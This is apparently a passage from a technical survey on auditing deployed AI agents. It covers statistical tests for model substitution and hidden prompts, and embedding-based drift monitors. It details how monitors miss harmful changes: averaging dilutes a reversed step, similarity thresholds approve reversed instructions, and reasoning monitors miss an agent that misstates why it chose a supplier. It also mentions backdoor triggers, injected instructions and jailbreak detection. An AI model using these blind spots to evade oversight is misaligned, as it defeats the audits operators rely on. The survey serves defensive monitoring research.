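The distances mostly reflect a model's ancestry. Three Hermes models had the same style of conversational training on different base models, and each remained closer to its own base than to the other two. Training for step-by-step reasoning had a much larger effect, and put one Qwen3 model about 14 times as far from its four siblings as they were from each other. There is no reason to think its goal was more unusual than those of the Hermes models. Part of its distance may come from how often it called no tool or used the wrong format.

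### Hidden prompts

Providers sometimes add their own instructions to what a user sends. Wang and colleagues measured how this affects four tests by adding a system prompt to five small models. The prompt was a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. Any alarm was false in the sense that the model's weights had not changed.

| Test | Blank space | One sentence | Customer service | Total |
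|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing (Hamming kernel) | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 10 of 15 |
| Rank-based test | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 8 of 15 |
| MMD on embeddings of the answers | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 15 |
| AgentProv | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 15 |

The rank-based test checks how probable the tokens of an answer are under the reference model. AgentProv's one false alarm came from a model that changed the format of its tool calls under the customer-service prompt.

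The 1 in 15 figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only five models, each used three times. AgentProv did worse in a further experiment, raising false alarms for two of six models when the added prompt was the kind of protocol that real agent software uses. It raised none when the prompt was about being helpful, harmless and honest. With each prompt, Model Equality Testing raised false alarms for four of the six models, and the rank-based test did so for all six.

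Whether low sensitivity to prompts is desirable depends on what the auditor wants to detect. Suppose a provider adds "order from supplier A where possible" to the purchasing agent's instructions. The weights are unchanged, so a test of the model's identity should not flag a change. But the agent now overpays, and an auditor of deployed behavior would count the failure to flag this as a miss. AgentProv would probably not detect such an instruction using probes about calendars and email. Model Equality Testing might, but a blank space can also trigger it, so the auditor could infer little about the cause from a positive result.

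The experiment can't show how either test performs on harmful instructions, because none of its prompts was designed to change the agent's goals. To find such instructions, an auditor would again need probes in which supplier A is not the cheapest.

Instructions can affect tool choice when they address it. To try to fool AgentProv, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini pose as GPT-4o, with prompts that gave either GPT-4o's overall pattern of tool use or examples of its choices. The test detected the substitution every time. The prompts changed GPT-4o-mini's choices but did not bring them closer to GPT-4o's. The distance was $6.4\times10^{-5}$ without any imitation and $8.2\times10^{-5}$ with the examples.

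### A different model in some of the runs

A provider could also answer some requests with the advertised model and the rest with a cheaper one. Detecting an agent that pursues another goal only some of the time is the same statistical problem. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the runs comes from a different source, the squared MMD should be $\varepsilon^2$ times what it would be if all of them did. An experiment by Wang and colleagues can be used to check this.

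They mixed answers from GPT-4o with answers from GPT-4o-mini. The statistic didn't fall to zero even when all answers came from GPT-4o, because two finite samples always differ a little. Taking that remainder, $0.75\times10^{-5}$, as constant noise gives the prediction

$$T\approx \varepsilon^2\,(6.7-0.75)\times10^{-5}+0.75\times10^{-5}.$$

| Share from GPT-4o-mini ($\varepsilon$) | Predicted $T$ ($\times10^{-5}$) | Observed $T$ ($\times10^{-5}$) | Alarm |
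|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | (used for the fit) | 6.7 | yes |
| 80% | 4.6 | 4.5 | yes |
| 70% | 3.7 | 3.6 | yes |
| 60% | 2.9 | 2.9 | yes |
| 50% | 2.2 | 2.5 | no |
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.2 | no |
| 0% | (used for the fit) | 0.75 | no |

The agreement is close. It also means that a test that easily detects a complete substitution can miss one that affects half of all runs. These two models make unusually similar tool choices, and a substitution between less similar models would be detectable at a smaller share of runs.

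Wang and colleagues also tested a model that had already seen the probes. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on the tool choices of the 7-billion-parameter version, using 48 templates. The test detected no difference between the two models on those templates (p = 1.00), but it did detect one on 12 templates that the small model had not seen (p = 0.013). Probes can therefore stop working once they leak into training data, whether or not anyone meant to cheat, so auditors should keep some of them private.

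### How much an unchanged agent varies

How well all these tests can detect a change depends on how much an agent's behavior varies when nothing has changed. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this variation for six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding a free hour in a calendar or emailing a colleague. Each model did each task ten times with the same prompt, 1,140 runs in total. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

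Yagubyan compared the order of the agents' tool calls by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer sequence. For example, "search, compare, order" and "search, order" differ by one deletion in three calls, so their similarity is 0.67. The average similarity between two runs of the same task was 0.87. The arguments of the calls, such as search terms, dates and recipients, overlapped less, at 0.69 on average. The final messages were identical less than 5% of the time.

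Tool sequences are therefore a good feature for a test with few runs, because a real change stands out against little noise. Among combinations of model and task with above-average consistency in their tool sequences, 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% among the others. Consistency in the arguments was not significantly related to correctness, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in them is benign.

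That conclusion holds for the ordinary variation Yagubyan measured, but it isn't a good reason to drop arguments from an audit. None of the agents Yagubyan tested had been altered to do harm, and the scoring checked only a few key arguments, such as the recipient of an email. A harmful change can be confined to one argument, as it was when the purchasing agent made payments to a new account. It makes more sense to keep the arguments that determine who receives what, and to leave out search terms and the wording of messages.

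Yagubyan also found that 60% of the first differences between two runs occurred in the first two calls, and suggests monitoring only those calls to save effort. This could catch runs that go wrong early, but it would miss an agent that searches and compares as usual and then orders from the wrong supplier, since the order comes last.

Vague requests caused more variation than precise ones. For tasks like "What should I focus on this week?", the overlap in arguments was 0.52, compared with 0.72 for the rest. Using precise tasks in a probe therefore reduces the noise, but it also leaves the agent less freedom, and an agent's preferences are most likely to show when it has some freedom.

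In live use, requests also differ in wording. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) tested the effect of this by rewriting 1,530 questions from two mathematics benchmarks and one that requires combining facts from several documents. Some rewrites changed the words that carry the meaning, by paraphrasing the question or substituting synonyms. Others changed only the presentation, by reordering sentences, reformatting the text or adding an irrelevant remark. All were supposed to leave the correct answer the same.

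Ten models answered the original and rewritten questions, either by reasoning in steps or by alternating between reasoning and actions. After Zhang and Guo matched the rewrites by the amount of text changed, paraphrases and synonyms altered a model's answer 19.7 percentage points more often than changes in presentation did. Paraphrases and synonyms altered answers more often in 64 of 68 combinations of model, benchmark and method. Without the Qwen models, the overall difference was 11.1 points.

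The size of this effect is open to doubt. Zhang and Guo did not rerun the original questions, so we don't know how many answers would have changed anyway, though that noise should affect both kinds of rewrite about equally and mostly cancel out of the difference between them. A more serious problem is that a small, 3-billion-parameter model wrote the paraphrases and a somewhat larger one checked them. Any paraphrase that accidentally changed the question's meaning would have counted as an inconsistency of the agent. The effect also nearly vanished on a stronger model that Zhang and Guo had kept aside for a final test. In the four combinations where they expected a clear effect, the difference averaged 1.1 points.

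In the recorded runs of that stronger model, the first action after a paraphrase was as close to the original as after a change in presentation, but from the second step on the model's reasoning moved further away. Something similar could happen in live logs if a firm's staff begin to phrase their requests differently, perhaps because of the wording on a new form. The agent's reasoning would shift even though the agent, the products and the prices were the same. Weighting the runs by type of product would not correct for this, because the mix of products would not have changed.

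### Changes that pass/fail tests miss

Businesses usually check an updated agent by counting how many tasks it completes. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, argues that this throws away most of the information in a run. AgentAssay instead summarizes each run in 14 numbers, which describe such things as the mix of tools, the number of steps, the length of the output, errors and recoveries, and cost. It then compares the averages before and after an update with *Hotelling's test*, a version of the familiar t-test for several features at once. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ runs, average features $\bar f_1$ and $\bar f_2$, and $S$ for the covariance matrix of the features, the statistic is

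$$T^2=\frac{n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,(\bar f_1-\bar f_2)^{\top}S^{-1}(\bar f_1-\bar f_2).$$

The factor $S^{-1}$ scales differences relative to the usual variation between runs, so a small change in a very stable feature can produce a large test statistic. Suppose the purchasing agent's notes average 40 words with a standard deviation of 2, and after an update they average 43. With 20 runs on each side, this feature alone gives $T^2=22.5$, far above the single-feature threshold of 4.1. If the agent never overpaid before the update but does so in 2 of the 20 new runs, overpayment alone gives only about 2.1. Tested separately, the change in note length would be significant and the overpayment would not.

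Bhardwaj tried the method on agents for online shopping, customer support and programming, using four models. In the results table, tests that only counted passes and failures had zero statistical power, because every agent passed every task throughout and there was no change in the pass rate to detect. Tests using the 14-number summary had 86% power with about 20 runs per check, though the paper gives this figure as 79% or 80% elsewhere.

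The 86% is harder to interpret because Bhardwaj does not describe changing the agents in this experiment or comparing an unchanged agent with itself as a control. Bhardwaj reports that experiments with deliberately damaged agents are still in preparation. For now, we know only that 86% of the comparisons raised an alarm, which is the test's power if the agents had changed and its false alarm rate if they had not.

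Passing every task also doesn't rule out a true failure rate well above zero. The pass/fail version that stops as soon as it has enough evidence used 22 runs on average. An agent that passes 22 out of 22 could still have a true failure rate of up to 13%, at 95% confidence. With 100 passes out of 100, the rate could still be up to 3%.

If a properly controlled experiment finds a real change in the summary but none in the pass rate, the change could be an early warning or a false alarm. For example, after one update, the purchasing agent stops comparing suppliers and orders from the first one listed. It still passes every task because the first supplier in the test catalog happens to be the cheapest. After another update, the agent fetches all the offers in one call instead of three, and still picks the cheapest. Both updates reduce the number of tool calls and leave the pass rate at 100%.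 To distinguish them, the auditor has to change the order of the suppliers and see whether the agent starts to overpay.

An investigator could find out how often such alarms are early warnings by collecting many updates after which agents still pass all their tests, noting which updates set off the alarm, and then testing all the agents on new, harder tasks. If failures were no more common after an alarm than without one, the alarm would be useless as a warning. None of the experiments on swapped models and altered prompts described here, including Bhardwaj's, has such a follow-up.

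There is good evidence that agents can behave differently and still succeed equally well. *Agent Behavior Maps* compares 100 language models as agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent acts through text commands. In one task the paper shows in detail, all eleven models displayed succeeded, some by a short route and others by a longer one. The paper's method maps models by the probabilities they assign to actions recorded in a shared set of runs, so the models don't have to perform the tasks themselves. Even among models with similar success rates, those closer together on the map tended to take more similar actions. How an agent acts is therefore a stable property that success rates don't capture, but in these tasks it may be unrelated to whether the agent pursues the assigned goal.

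### Required steps and optional habits

Separating the steps a task requires from those an agent adds by habit can make the comparison more specific. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, did this to find out whether companies train their agents on the output of competitors' models. They define a tool as mandatory for a task if every model that completed the task used it, and as optional if only some did. To cancel a flight, for instance, every agent has to call the cancellation tool, but some also look up the reservation first.

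Their measure, *action graph similarity*, combines how closely agents match in which optional tools they use, how they order their calls (such as checking a record after changing it), and how they reuse earlier results. To test it on a known case, they retrained Qwen2.5-14B on 200 customer-service runs by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then measured how similar the retrained model was to Claude and to an unrelated model, DeepSeek R1. They compared the measure with graph edit distance, which treats all tool calls alike.

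| Similarity measure | To Claude, before and after | To DeepSeek R1, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Action graph similarity | 0.59 → 0.72 | 0.64 → 0.59 |
| Similarity by graph edit distance | 0.42 → 0.65 | 0.39 → 0.59 |

The retrained model became more similar to both models by edit distance, probably because it had improved at the tasks and took more of the steps that any successful agent takes. Its action graph similarity rose only toward Claude, the model it had learned from. This single experiment involved one student and one teacher, but it shows that the choice of features can determine whether a test measures general competence or the influence of a particular model.

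A change in an optional step can still matter to an auditor of goals, because Yang and colleagues' definition counts a step as optional if even one agent succeeds without it on the tasks tested. Optional steps therefore include choosing between two equivalent search tools, but also looking up a reservation before canceling it, which matters when a customer gives the wrong number. For the purchasing agent, asking a third supplier for a price would be optional if that supplier was never the cheapest in the tests. An agent that dropped this step would do just as well on the old tasks, but would overpay once the third supplier became the cheapest.

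## Experiments on embedding-based monitoring

Embeddings seem to remove the need to decide which tools, steps or arguments a test should measure. The neural network that produces them, called an *encoder*, learns to give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors. A monitor can raise an alarm when the vectors of an agent's text move away from a reference. This is useful for auditing goals only if the vectors move more when the agent does something different than when it words the same thing differently, and in most experiments so far they don't.

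### From text to alarm

The embedded text can be a single step, the final output, the visible reasoning or the complete run. Most monitors scale each vector to length 1 and compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For unit vectors, the cosine also determines the distance:

$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 2\,\bigl(1-\cos(u,v)\bigr).$$

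The simplest monitor compares the embeddings of two texts and raises an alarm when their cosine similarity falls below a fixed threshold. For example, the purchasing agent might restate each request before it starts work, and the firm could stop any run where the similarity between the request and the restatement is below 0.60.

A *centroid monitor* averages the embeddings of runs that people have approved, averages those of recent runs, and measures the cosine between the two averages. This is close to a kernel test. If the kernel is the cosine itself, a run's features are its embedding, so the MMD is the distance between the two averages. A centroid monitor therefore misses any change that leaves the average in place. For example, if half of the agent's notes become terser and the other half become more elaborate, the changes can cancel out. A Gaussian kernel on the same embeddings would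 detect this, given enough runs.

*Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning* (Bruin, 2025) reports simulations in which vector-based metrics responded quickly to small shifts but saturated early. This makes them better suited to early warning than to measuring how far a system has shifted.

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a working monitor for coding agents. It compares each user request with short descriptions of good practice and of known mistakes, and averages the cosine similarities to the three closest descriptions of each kind. Wang decided against using the centroid of the descriptions because averaging 25 different ones gives a generic vector that is slightly similar to everything. On real coding sessions, with a language model as judge, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.83. (The AUROC is the chance that a monitor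 ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Because the monitor embeds the user's requests and not the agent's actions, it can flag a request that resembles past trouble but can't detect a change in how the agent handles ordinary requests.

In Wang's experiments, these scores also depended strongly on wording. When the descriptions were written as maxims, such as "verify before claiming done", the AUROC on a synthetic test set was 0.51. Rewriting them as first-person sentences about concrete actions, which look more like users' requests, raised it to 0.79 with no other change. In live use, automated system messages set off false alarms because they contained technical words that also appeared in the descriptions of mistakes.

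### How averaging dilutes a bad step

To get one vector for a run of many steps, monitors commonly use *mean pooling*, which averages the embeddings of the steps. Let $m$ be the average of $n$ unit vectors $e_1,\dots,e_n$, and replace step $j$ by a different step with embedding $e_j'$. The new average $m'$ satisfies

$$\lVert m'-m\rVert=\frac{\lVert e_j'-e_j\rVert}{n}\le\frac{2}{n},$$

because two unit vectors are at most 2 apart. In a run of 100 steps, changing one step therefore moves the average by at most 0.02.

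Even that would require the new embedding to point in exactly the opposite direction, which hardly ever happens with text. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured a cosine of 0.9608 between an instruction to withhold a study drug from certain patients and the same instruction with "withhold" changed to "administer". The two vectors are 0.28 apart, so reversing one step in 100 this way would move the average by 0.0028. Ordinary variation between runs is much larger. If corresponding steps in two runs of an unchanged agent have an average cosine of 0.7 and vary independently, the averages of the two runs will be about $\sqrt{0.6/100}=0.077$ apart.

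When the monitor embeds each step separately, mean pooling also discards the order of the steps, so the monitor can't detect whether the agent asked for approval before or after a payment.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested pooled embeddings on agent plans into which GPT-5 had inserted one to three wrong steps. Three standard anomaly detectors reached F1 scores of 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69. Flagging every plan would have scored about 0.63, so the pooled embeddings helped little. A network that processes the steps in order and compares them with the task scored 0.92. Advani attributes the detectors' poor results to the averaging used in pooling, but a version of the network trained only to reproduce sequences of steps scored 0.75, while one trained only to match plans to tasks scored 0.82. Much of the improvement thus came from taking the task into account.

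Dilution also occurs inside a single text, since many encoders average over its tokens. Ciziks, Meirelles and Gerosa (2026), in *Exploring Semantic Stability Across Reviews in the Linux Kernel*, embedded successive versions of functions from Linux. Functions that programmers had edited during review had an average cosine of 0.990 with their first version. Pairs of unrelated functions averaged 0.909, so nearly all of this encoder's useful range lies above 0.9. Even individual revisions that changed more than 100 lines left an average cosine of 0.982. Ciziks and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether the functions kept their purpose or the encoder missed the changes.

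Their encoder also cuts off each text after 512 tokens. With that limit, a monitor that embeds a purchasing agent's whole run as one text might leave out the order the agent places, because it comes last.

One way to avoid dilution across steps is to score each step separately. Wadhwa and Nath (2026), in *TripletAD*, trained a small network on step embeddings from failed agent runs, and it located the failing step more often than six other methods. The training requires more than a handful of labeled failures. On a collection of speech recordings, the method's average precision was 0.394 with 43 labeled anomalies and 0.093 with ten. Within a step, *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) found that averaging over all tokens works better than using only the last one, because errors often occur in the middle, in the reasoning or in the arguments of a tool call. *Streaming Hallucination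 Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes another option, taking the largest value of each coordinate across tokens so that neutral tokens can't dilute a strong signal.

An auditor without labeled failures could score each run by its most unusual step, but this method flags more ordinary runs by mistake as runs get longer. If 1% of ordinary steps exceed the threshold for flagging, independently of each other, then 63% of ordinary 100-step runs will contain at least one that does.

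### An audit of similarity thresholds

Frias's audit is the most direct test of whether a cosine threshold can detect a change in meaning. It covers software components that compare two texts and make a decision at a fixed cutoff, including a guard in a production system that checked whether a rewritten instruction kept its original meaning.

A writer usually reverses an instruction by changing or adding a word or two, but may replace nearly all the words to restate it faithfully. In Frias's texts, natural reversals and their originals had about 72% of their combined distinct words in common, while full restatements and their originals had about 6%. A check whose score responds mostly to wording will therefore rate a reversal as closer to the original than a faithful restatement.

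To separate meaning from wording, Frias built a two-by-two collection of texts. Each original instruction or hypothesis has variants with the same or the opposite decision, and with high or low word overlap. For a purchasing agent, the four variants of "Do not order from suppliers without a safety certificate" might look like this:

| | Most words shared | Few words shared |
|---|---|---|
| **Same decision** | Do not order from any supplier without a safety certificate | Buy only from vendors whose safety paperwork is in place |
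| **Opposite decision** | Do order from suppliers without a safety certificate | Missing safety paperwork is no obstacle to buying from a vendor |

Frias tested nine encoder configurations on 80 pairs, built from ten originals for each of two tasks. One task was to judge whether two hypotheses were distinct, and the other was to judge whether a constraint had survived rewriting.

All nine embedding configurations measured word overlap very well, with AUROCs of 0.975 to 1.000. When overlap was held constant, their AUROCs for separating same from opposite decisions ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The production system's configuration scored 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

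When Frias instead compared only close reversals with distant restatements, as people naturally write them, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 encoder-task combinations, meaning that every reversal scored as more similar to its original than any faithful restatement did to its own. Frias suggests that such uncontrolled comparisons may explain the common belief that embeddings cannot represent negation at all.

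The production guard raised an alarm when cosine similarity fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 edits that broke the meaning of an instruction, and it caught none, because the lowest similarity was 0.832. It also passed all 15 faithful rewrites. A stricter threshold would have helped little, because even with a cutoff tuned on the test data, *balanced accuracy* (the average of the share of bad edits caught and the share of good ones passed) never exceeded 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

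The guard's encoder did worst on some of the most dangerous edits. The table gives the AUROC for four kinds of edit. A value below 0.5 means the harmful edits tended to be scored as more similar to the original than the faithful rewrites were.

| Edit | First set of texts | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" becomes "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
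| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

The two strongest encoder configurations did better, reaching AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90 when Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original. Their vectors therefore contain information about the decision. But the best cutoff differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs with high and low word overlap, so no single threshold works for both.

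Frias then tried three repairs. Using one of the strongest encoders in the same kind of guard gave a balanced accuracy of 0.433 on held-out texts from a separate writing session. A rule that combined the cosine with the word overlap reached 0.750 on the first set of guard texts but only 0.533 on the held-out set, although Frias had predicted that it would pass. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another fell from an AUROC of 0.831 to 0.533. A team that tested the combined rule only on its own examples would have deployed it and gotten results little better than chance.

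The audit is small. Each cell of the design has ten pairs per task, one annotator supplied the labels, one language model wrote the texts, and only one production system was audited end to end. Most results for individual encoders are compatible with chance. The conclusion about the guard is firmer, because none of the 56 harmful edits came near its threshold.

### Negation, role swaps and quantities

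Larger studies confirm parts of this. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took sentence pairs with human similarity ratings and added a negated version of the first sentence in each pair. A widely used encoder gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a cosine of 0.88 with a paraphrase and 0.96 with its negation. The encoders placed the paraphrase closer than the negation in 77% of the pairs that people had rated nearly equivalent. Among pairs rated roughly similar, the negation was closer about half the time.

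It matters whether an encoder reacts differently to a negation than to an equally small harmless edit. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) inserted either "not" or an article such as "the" at random places in Dutch and English sentences. One encoder separated the two edits almost perfectly on short Dutch descriptions of skills. With FastText, an older method, adding the article moved the embedding further than adding the negation did. A third encoder reacted strongly to almost any inserted word, apparently because the insertion shifted the positions of the other words.

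A role swap keeps every word in a sentence but changes who does what to whom, as when "The snake bites the tiger" becomes "The tiger bites the snake". A method that averages word vectors gives both sentences the same vector, but encoders that take word order into account can distinguish them. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) produces role swaps automatically by converting a sentence into a graph of its meaning, altering the graph and generating a new sentence from it. In samples of the output, which also included negations and other edits, human annotators agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of cases. An auditor could use such a generator to test how well an encoder distinguishes role swaps before relying on it.

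For monitoring the purchasing agent, the most serious weakness of embeddings is probably their handling of numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 widely used encoders on synthetic financial text and found that they generally capture numerical details poorly, such as the difference between 2% and 20% growth. Overpayment is a difference between two numbers, so an auditor would do better to extract the prices and compare them directly.

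### From pairs of texts to samples of runs

These failures concern single pairs. Unlike a threshold on pairs, a two-sample test can detect a reversal even if it moves the embedding no further than a paraphrase does, as long as the movement is consistent, because random variation averages out over many runs.

In the 100-step run, one reversed step moves the average embedding by 0.0028. A test that compares average embeddings at a 5% false alarm rate would need about 300 runs on each side to detect this change 80% of the time, assuming that every June run contains the reversal, that it always moves the vector in the same direction, and that ordinary variation is spread evenly over 100 directions. Collecting 300 runs on each side is feasible, but the test would need about 30,000 if only one June run in ten contained the reversal.

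The test can also detect an update that rewords the step without changing the decision. The most heavily reworded of Frias's faithful controls had a cosine of 0.869 with its original. A consistent rewording of that size moves the average almost twice as far as the reversal does, so the test can detect it with only about 90 runs.

A monitor that compares pairs of embeddings against a fixed threshold therefore misses the reversal. A two-sample test on embeddings detects the reversal given enough runs, but it also flags the harmless rewording, and needs fewer runs to do so. The embedding test that gave few false alarms in the hidden-prompt experiment might have given more with larger samples.

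*Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) proposes to reduce false alarms from differences too small to matter by testing whether the new sample is substantively worse than the old one, rather than whether the two are equal. It judges this by how many outliers the new sample contains. With embeddings, however, a text can be an outlier because of unusual phrasing as well as unusual conduct.

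An auditor could also emphasize the parts of the vector that encode the decision. Cao calculated how much each coordinate helps to place paraphrases closer than negations, and gave the helpful coordinates more weight. This improved the encoders' handling of negation without retraining them. An auditor could do the same with pairs that matter for the job, such as "buys the cheapest part" and "buys from the usual supplier". The auditor would then be looking for a particular change. Given Frias's failed repairs, it would be sensible to check the weights on texts by other writers. Having a single model paraphrase all the texts first probably wouldn't remove the differences in style, since Sun and colleagues' classifier could still identify the original model after paraphrasing.

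### The shape of the cloud

Some researchers look for changes in the shape formed by many embeddings instead of changes in their average position. *Persistent homology*, a mathematical method for describing such shapes, places a small ball around each vector and grows all the balls at the same rate. As the balls grow, separate groups of points merge, and loops may form and later fill in. The list of radii at which these events happen describes the shape at every scale, and a monitor can compare the lists from two periods.

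*Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams* (Yang, 2026) compared 8 measures of this kind with 6 conventional ones on streams of text inputs to language models. One experiment rearranged the embeddings without moving their centroid, so a centroid monitor would have detected nothing. A measure based on the radii at which groups merge reached an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.782 for MMD with a Gaussian kernel, the best conventional method. When the mix of subtopics changed instead, conventional methods did better. All methods had only moderate power to detect changes in style.

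The test is still sensitive to style, even though its power on one window of text is only moderate. More data would make alarms about style more frequent, as with any consistent difference, though an auditor might prefer a test with low sensitivity to style.

The advantage over MMD may also depend on the kernel's bandwidth. In *How fine a change can moments see?*, Kaleche (2026) altered real embeddings without changing their mean or covariance. MMD had an AUROC of 0.60 with the bandwidth set by the median rule, and 1.00 with a bandwidth of a quarter of the median or less. The best version of persistent homology nearly matched the higher score but took four to five times as long to compute. Another version, which summarized the same information differently, missed every altered window at a 1% false alarm rate.

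Kaleche also gives the rule that the bandwidth should match the size of the change. In the experiments behind this rule, a tight cluster of known radius replaced a small fraction of the vectors in each window. The best bandwidth was typically 1.12 times that radius. If a purchasing agent's improper orders formed such a cluster, a narrow kernel could detect them where the median rule fails. The auditor would not know the radius in advance, but could try several bandwidths and combine the results.

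We learn more from both studies about the geometry of embeddings than about agents. Kaleche moved the vectors directly, without changing any text, so it's unclear what behavior would produce the same movements. A harmless new product line might form a tight cluster just as improper orders would.

### Tests on hidden states

A tester with access to a model's weights can skip the separate encoder and use the model's *hidden states*, the vectors it computes internally while processing a text. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026) uses a two-sample test on hidden states to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The test compares a batch of incoming prompts with a reference batch that contains no attacks, because filters that examine one prompt at a time can miss an attacker who tries many variations.

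On a collection of jailbreaks against a Llama 3 model, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also identifies the features of the hidden states that differ between the batches, so a person can investigate what caused the alarm. Here, the features revealed two largely separate groups of attacks, those that surround the harmful request with an elaborate setup and those that state it directly. An auditor could use these features, like a classifier's importance scores, to see whether an alarm came from longer notes or from a particular supplier.

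The experiment concerns changes in what users send to one fixed model. Comparing a model before and after an update is harder because retraining changes the hidden states, so the same text produces different vectors. A tester can avoid this by running both sets of transcripts through a single frozen model. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* reports that its method for detecting failed runs performed only slightly worse with hidden states from a model other than the one that produced the runs. But the test can then detect only differences that appear in the transcripts, as with an ordinary encoder.

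*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (2026) studies something closer to a change in goals. It applies persistent homology to the hidden states of six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters under two attacks. In one, text that the model processes contains hidden instructions, and in the other, retraining plants a secret trigger. Both attacks produced a consistent signature, which could help an auditor distinguish hostile changes from harmless ones if ordinary retraining and legitimate new instructions don't produce it too.

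### Embedding the reasoning

Visible reasoning looks like a promising text to embed, because a change in an agent's reasons may come before a change in its results. *Recursive Governance*, which gave the example of the agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications for different reasons, proposes a monitor for this. It joins all the reasoning steps of a run into one text and embeds it. The average over a set of validated runs gives a reference direction $g$, and the average over the most recent runs gives $p_t$. The drift is

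$$D_t = 1-\cos(g,p_t).$$

For the riskiest agents, the reference contains 500 runs and the recent window contains 100. The alarm threshold comes from repeatedly drawing a pair of samples of those sizes from the validated runs and computing $D_t$ between them.

The threshold needs to be set with the same sample sizes as in actual use. A simpler method splits the 500 validated runs into halves and measures the drift between them. In simulation, a threshold set this way for a 5% false alarm rate flagged unchanged agents about 90% of the time. This happens because random drift is roughly proportional to the sum of the inverse sample sizes, which is 50% larger in actual use (1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012) than for the two halves (1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008). In the simulation's 128 dimensions, random drift varies by only about 12% around its average, so an unchanged agent almost always exceeds the threshold.

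In a simulation that used random vectors as agents, the monitor with matched samples passed all ten unchanged agents and caught all seven altered ones. The alteration was a large rotation that produced drift 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold. The simulation shows that the threshold works as intended, but not that a change in a real agent's reasons would move the embeddings of its reasoning.

Several of the problems with other texts also apply here. A single reversed judgment in a long chain of reasoning moves the vector very little, while an instruction to explain decisions in more detail may move it a lot. Under the proposed rules, drift of up to 1.5 times the threshold triggers a human review, and greater drift takes the agent offline. A large but harmless change of style could therefore shut down a sound agent. The paper also acknowledges that written reasoning does not always reflect how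 a model reached its answer. If an agent favored a supplier but kept writing that it chose the lowest price, the monitor would have little to detect.

Because an updated model may phrase its reasoning differently and trigger false alarms, the proposal requires operators to suspend the agent after each model update, discard the old reference and build a new one from the updated agent's runs. If the update also changed the agent's goal, the new goal becomes part of the reference. The main protection is then the validation of the new runs, which includes behavioral tests and a human check of at least 10% of the reasoning traces. Checking 50 of 500 runs would probably miss favoritism that appears in only 1% of them.

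## Tests applied to rewards and behavior scores

A test on embeddings reacts to rewording because the vectors encode style as well as substance. To avoid this, an auditor can reduce each run to a number that measures something the firm cares about, then test whether the numbers have changed. This *behavior score* can come from a reward function, a fixed rule or a judge. For the purchasing agent, the obvious score is the overpayment $c(\tau)$. Longer notes don't change it, so they can't set off an alarm.

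An auditor who can score every run still needs a statistical test to tell whether a rise from 6 overpayments in 100 runs to 11 in 100 could be due to chance.

### Rewards within a run

When an agent receives a reward at every step, the simplest score for a run (an *episode*) is the average reward, but this can discard most of the information. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that rewards within an episode depend on each other and that some steps are much noisier than others.

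Their method uses a set of reference episodes to estimate the average reward at each of the $T$ steps and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much each step's reward varies and how the steps vary together. For the rewards $X$ of a new episode, the statistic is a weighted sum:

$$s(X)=\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}X=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_tX_t,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The test raises an alarm when $s$, added up over the new episodes, falls below a threshold. If the steps are independent, each weight is one divided by the variance of that step, so noisy steps count less. If they are correlated, the weights also correct for noise that several steps share.

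Greenberg and Mannor prove that this test is the most powerful one possible if the rewards are normally distributed and every step loses the same amount. Without normality, it is still at least as powerful as a test on the plain mean when there are many episodes. For $K$ episodes in which each step loses $\epsilon/\sqrt K$, the power of the two tests approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(q_\alpha+\frac{\epsilon T}{\sqrt{\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma\mathbf 1}}\right)\ \text{(plain mean)}\quad\le\quad\Phi\!\left(q_\alpha+\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}\right)\ \text{(weighted)},$$

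with $q_\alpha=-1.645$ for a 5% false alarm rate. The inequality follows from $T^2\le(\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1)$, a case of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

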